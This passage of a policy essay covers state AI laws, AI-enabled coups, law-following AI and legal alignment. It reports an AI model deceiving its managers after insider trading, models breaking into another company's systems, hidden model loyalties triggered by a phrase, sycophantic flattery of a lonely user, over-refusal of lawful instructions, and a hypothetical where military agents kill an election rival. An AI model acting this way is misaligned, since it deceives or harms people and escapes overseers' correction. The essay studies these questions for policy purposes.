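The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer that states may not unduly burden that commerce even when Congress has not legislated. The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' challenge because the ban treated Californian and outside farmers alike. A law can still fail under an older test if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

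Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The department can argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so New York's rules in effect govern engineers in San Francisco, and that a developer might be unable to obey conflicting rules from several states. The states can reply that their laws apply equally to local companies, that the three frontier statutes are nearly the same, and that their residents would be among the victims of a catastrophe.

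There is no known ruling on whether a state's frontier AI law unconstitutionally regulates commerce outside the state. After National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the states have the stronger position, but their rules on internal use of models are more open to challenge than their other rules. In that case, California was regulating meat sold in its own shops, whereas a model that a San Francisco company uses only internally has not entered New York's market.

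### AI that helps people escape legal checks

All these limits assume that officials need other people to carry out their orders. Someone who wants to rig an election or ignore a court needs clerks, police officers and soldiers, and some of them will refuse or reveal the plan. Very capable AI could remove much of the need for these people.

Mass surveillance used to be limited by its cost as well as by law, but AI is removing the cost limit. If a million people each send 50 messages a day, reading all 50 million would take 50,000 analysts who each read 1,000 a day. At 100 tokens a message and a price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read them for $5,000 a day.

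*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only one person. A company's executives could train hidden loyalties into models that governments and armies later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade faster than anyone could respond. The argument rests on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and nobody has yet attempted such a coup. But some of the conditions for one already exist, since developers use unreleased models internally and the government helps choose who gets early access to others.

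The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why neither should be solely responsible for preventing abuses of power. Anthropic's two restrictions might have prevented one. But Hegseth reasonably objected to unelected executives having a veto over the military, and a company that can refuse a government's lawful requests can also refuse for selfish reasons. Congress is better placed to set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because its laws would bind every supplier and every administration. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

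Other proposals are meant to keep any one group from having sole control. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers let outside experts check models for hidden loyalties, keep records of how their own staff use the most powerful systems, and share important capabilities with several parts of government instead of one leader's office. The Center for American Progress wants any executive order restricting a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override.

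Sharing access to dangerous models conflicts with the security reasons for restricting it. Congress could reduce the conflict by giving its own technical staff and the courts' experts supervised access, without copies of the weights. Checking for hidden loyalties is harder, because a model could behave normally through thousands of tests and change only when it encountered a particular person or phrase. Legislators could also require government AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, because these systems could replace officials who might have refused.

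## Requiring AI systems to obey the law

The threat of prison deters many people from breaking into a company's computers, but it does not deter an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself). Prosecutors cannot charge an agent because it is not a legal person. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, they did something that could have been a crime if a human had done it, but a court could hold only OpenAI or its staff responsible. Human liability may be enough when the people behind an agent are at fault and victims can sue them, but it fails when those people did nothing wrong or the law makes them immune.

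*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap with a hypothetical prison. A warden punishes a rude prisoner by forging a doctor's note. The pharmacist then stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it under the civil rights statute, which allows suits only against a "person". The medical staff acted in good faith, and in some states the prisoner cannot sue the state itself, so a prisoner there would get no compensation.

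### Duties without rights

Scholars have proposed law-following AI, meaning agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. Neither Congress nor the EU has enacted the proposal. Christoph Winter, one of its authors, recommended it to the European Parliament in July 2025, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that obeys the law only when breaking it would do its user more harm than good. A drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit for the same reason. AI henchmen could be better accomplices than people because they would not trade evidence for a lighter sentence and their users could erase their memories.

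O'Keefe and his co-authors would start by placing legal duties on the AI agent itself. A legal person, such as an adult or a company, has both rights and duties, while a young child has rights but few duties. They see no logical obstacle to the reverse, a "legal actor" that has duties but no rights. They acknowledge that slavery is an ugly precedent, because it imposed duties on people while denying them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares the idea with a category of entity in Spanish law that is not a legal person.

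Some critics say that treating software as an actor lets its makers escape blame. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the makers would have their own duty to ensure that the agent follows the law. They write that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but that if a knife could detect a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require that.

Many offences also require a state of mind, such as intent, and people disagree about whether software can have one. Courts could infer intent from an agent's instructions, behaviour and written reasoning, much as juries infer it from what people do. Legislators could instead remove the mental element from offences that apply to agents. For example, an agent would break the rule against fraud if it made a false statement to obtain property and a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm. The second approach is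 probably better for developers, because they can test for false statements more easily than for intentions.

Legal duties placed on an AI agent achieve little alone, because punishment does not deter the agent. The practical burden would fall on the people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. Courts could treat the use of a "henchman", an agent willing to break the law for its user, as negligence, or cancel a contract that such an agent obtained by deceit. For the most dangerous uses, an agent would have to pass a legal compliance test before anyone could deploy it.

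O'Keefe and his co-authors support such tests most confidently for agents that act for government, because immunity makes lawsuits a weak deterrent there. Soldiers must already disobey some unlawful orders, and agents that replaced them would need the same duty. In one of the article's scenarios, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and the agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that agents should receive no government power until they are proven to refuse illegal instructions. For private agents, the longer article leaves open whether testing should be compulsory and suggests that developers could at least disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

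Government could avoid the problem by not using AI agents. But it would then give up faster public services, and officials may need AI to supervise other AI that works too quickly for people to follow. Requiring AI agents to follow the law is a safeguard with fewer drawbacks, if it works.

After the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic, a supplier that voluntarily trains its model to refuse unlawful orders could lose its Pentagon business, because officials could argue that the model might wrongly refuse lawful orders too. Congress could remove this risk by making such refusals a condition of government contracts.

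### Law as a source of rules, methods and institutions

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which O'Keefe also co-wrote, sets out a wider research programme. Alignment means getting AI systems to behave as people want. Developers currently write most of the rules for how these systems should behave, and the public has little say in them.

Legal alignment would take some of those rules from the law. An agent writing an advertisement would make no fraudulent claims, because a human marketer may not make them. Developers could build agents this way without a new statute, by asking what the law would require if the agent were a person. California's SB 53 already uses a similar test in its definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, though the resulting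 duties fall on developers.

Methods of legal interpretation could help AI agents apply the rules that developers write. Suppose a developer forbids help with "guns, explosives and other dangerous items", and a user asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife. Judges often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the specific items before them. An agent that followed this convention would answer the question, as its developer could have predicted.

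Existing law offers models for trusting and overseeing AI agents. Agency law limits what employees and other representatives may do on someone's behalf, and sets out when they must ask for instructions and when they may delegate. Under similar rules, an AI agent told to find a conference venue could compare prices freely but would need the user's permission before letting a second agent sign the contract. Company law gives shareholders rights to information and control, and people who rely on an AI agent could have similar rights over it.

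Kolt and colleagues regard legal compliance as a minimum, because much harmful conduct is legal. For example, an AI system that flatters a lonely user for hours to keep them online may not be breaking any law.

### An order of doubtful legality

The principles in both proposals suggest a procedure for an agent that receives a doubtful order, though neither proposal gives one in full. Suppose an official at a state benefits agency tells an agent to stop payments to 4,000 households tonight because a data check suggests fraud. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that people on welfare are entitled to a hearing before the state ends their benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed disability payments to stop before a full hearing, partly because recipients could first respond in writing.

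The agent therefore needs to identify the benefit, read its statute, and find out whether the official has authority to stop the benefit and whether the households have had notice and a chance to reply. It should check these facts in the agency's records instead of relying on the official's word.

| What the agent finds | What it should do | Who reviews the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The official wants it to backdate notices that nobody sent | Refuse, and keep a record of the order | The agency's inspector general |
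| These are welfare payments, and nobody has held a hearing | Refuse to stop them, and offer to schedule hearings | The agency's lawyers, if the official objects |
| These are disability payments, and the households have had notice and a chance to reply | Proceed | A court, if a household sues |
| This is a new rent subsidy, on which no court has ruled | Pause and ask | The agency's lawyers, and later perhaps a court |

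While the agent waits for an answer about the rent subsidy, it can check the data again and draft notices. A few days' delay may cost the agency some fraudulent payments, but wrongly stopping the subsidy could get families evicted. If delay were the greater danger, as with an order to shut off a contaminated water supply, the agent should accept more legal risk. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents take some actions that may turn out to be illegal.

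To judge the risk, an agent could predict how a court would rule. Federal judges do something similar when they apply unsettled state law. The agent must consider only the legal merits, so it could not count on the households being too poor to sue, or on a judge taking a bribe. But many questions about government conduct never reach a court, and on those the agent would depend on the agency's lawyers. If those lawyers answered to the official who gave the order, asking them could become a formality. Someone outside that chain of command should therefore receive a record of every disputed order.

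### What tests have found

Published tests show more about whether models understand the law than whether they obey it. LegalBench, a set of tasks modelled on how lawyers analyse a problem, tests whether models can spot the legal issue, recall the rule, apply it and reach a conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-4 applied rules correctly 82.2 percent of the time, and its explanations passed 79.7 percent of the time. Models recalled the right rule only 59.2 percent of the time. These results date from 2023 and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which are far more capable and can look up a statute instead of recalling it.

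A model that understands a rule may still break it. In an experiment by the evaluator Apollo Research, GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio and received a tip about an unannounced merger. It traded on the tip, although it had been told that its managers disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the reason from them.

OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and found that, depending on the test, it refused 85 to 99 percent of requests that broke OpenAI's content rules and wrongly refused 15 to 29 percent of acceptable ones. The content rules only partly overlap with the law, so these figures are at best a rough guide to legal compliance.

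A few newer benchmarks test legal compliance directly, but Kolt and colleagues note that they cover narrow areas such as EU data protection law. They want tests in which agents carry out tasks such as hiring workers or building a website, and people do the same tasks for comparison. A government buyer would also need to know how often an agent gives in when an official repeats an unlawful order, claims an emergency or splits the order into innocent-looking steps. Even a perfect score would not show that an agent obeys the law in actual use if the model had recognised the test.

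### Why law instead of human values

A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe's informal 2022 version of the proposal, objected that the idea was unnecessary because an AI that follows human preferences would obey any clearly good law anyway. But this leaves open whose preferences the AI follows. In 2024, after Google tried to make its Gemini model's pictures of people more diverse, the model portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and critics accused the company of building its politics into the product. Voters can replace legislators who write bad laws, and courts can settle what laws mean, but no comparable process exists for a company's idea of good values.

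This argument is good in a democracy but poor in a dictatorship, where the law may be the main danger. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system clearly must not carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about laws such as a tax that falls unfairly on a minority with little political power, since an agent that chose which laws to follow would weaken the rule of law. They suggest one possible answer, which is to design agents to respect international human rights, but a repressive government would be unlikely to buy such an agent.

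The conflict is smaller for private agents. Most laws forbid actions rather than require them, so an agent can usually decline to help with a cruel but legal plan without breaking any law. An agent that administers a government programme may have a legal duty to act. If so, it could refuse only by breaking the law, and a person should take over the decision.

### Conflicting laws, loopholes and too many refusals

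Suppose an American company's agent, running on servers in Ireland, sells goods for a user in Texas to a customer in Germany. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the developer, the servers, the user and the people affected as possible grounds for choosing which country's law it must obey. They suggest starting from the existing rules courts use when laws conflict. Requiring agents to obey every country's law at once would be simpler, but the country with the strictest censorship would then determine what everyone's agents could write. The choice is much easier for government agents, which is another reason to begin with them. A Texas prison's agent, for example, would follow Texas and federal law.

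An agent could also obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025), in *Future frontiers for research in law and AI*, expect AI to find and exploit loopholes faster than legislators can close them, because constitutions deliberately make lawmaking slow. Kolt and his co-authors want agents to follow a law's spirit as well, and point out that judges already reject absurd readings. But a tax adviser who finds a legal loophole is doing the job properly, and it is unclear why an AI adviser should have to do less for its client.

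The practical objection most likely to determine whether anyone uses these agents is that they will refuse too many lawful instructions. Suppose 1 in 1,000 instructions to a government agent is unlawful, and the agent stops 99 percent of unlawful instructions and 1 percent of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 instructions, it would stop 99 unlawful ones and 999 lawful ones. About ten in eleven refusals would be mistakes, and officials would soon look for a way to disable the refusals. An unnecessary question is much less disruptive than a mistaken refusal, so an agent should refuse outright only in clear cases.

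Perfect obedience might be undesirable even if it were possible. Legislators write many laws assuming that people will sometimes break them, as when a driver speeds to a hospital. The law excuses some of these breaches, and an AI agent could take that into account. O'Keefe and colleagues would also limit the requirement to important laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law, and leave out offences like jaywalking. This makes the proposal more workable, but someone still has to list the laws. For government AI agents, the legislature should write the list, because an agency that chose its own could leave out laws it finds inconvenient.

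### Registering and identifying agents

A victim can do little about an agent's wrongdoing without knowing whose agent it was. Hadfield, who proposed a register of frontier models, has also proposed that autonomous agents be registered and identifiable. The legal alignment paper, which she co-wrote, compares registration with what society expects of companies. A company has to register before it can exist, so a customer it cheats can find out whom to sue.

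Suppose an agent sells 500 fake concert tickets and disappears. If it had to show an identifier linked to a registered owner, the ticket website could check the identifier before allowing the sale, and the police could start by investigating that owner afterwards. Identifiers for each agent would supplement a model register, which could not show whose agent sold the tickets if thousands of people ran agents on the same model.

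Identifiers could also include evidence of an agent's good behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents refuse to deal with any agent whose identifier does not show a minimum score on tests of legal compliance. They also raise the possibility of AI chips that run only certified agents. This restriction would be harder to evade, but it would give certificate issuers great power over what people could run.

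Criminals will not register their agents, and anyone with a model's published weights can run an agent without anyone's permission. A register would therefore depend mainly on banks, marketplaces and government offices refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Registration could also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist whose agent collects documents about a minister. The registry could reduce that danger by keeping owners' names confidential unless a court ordered their release.
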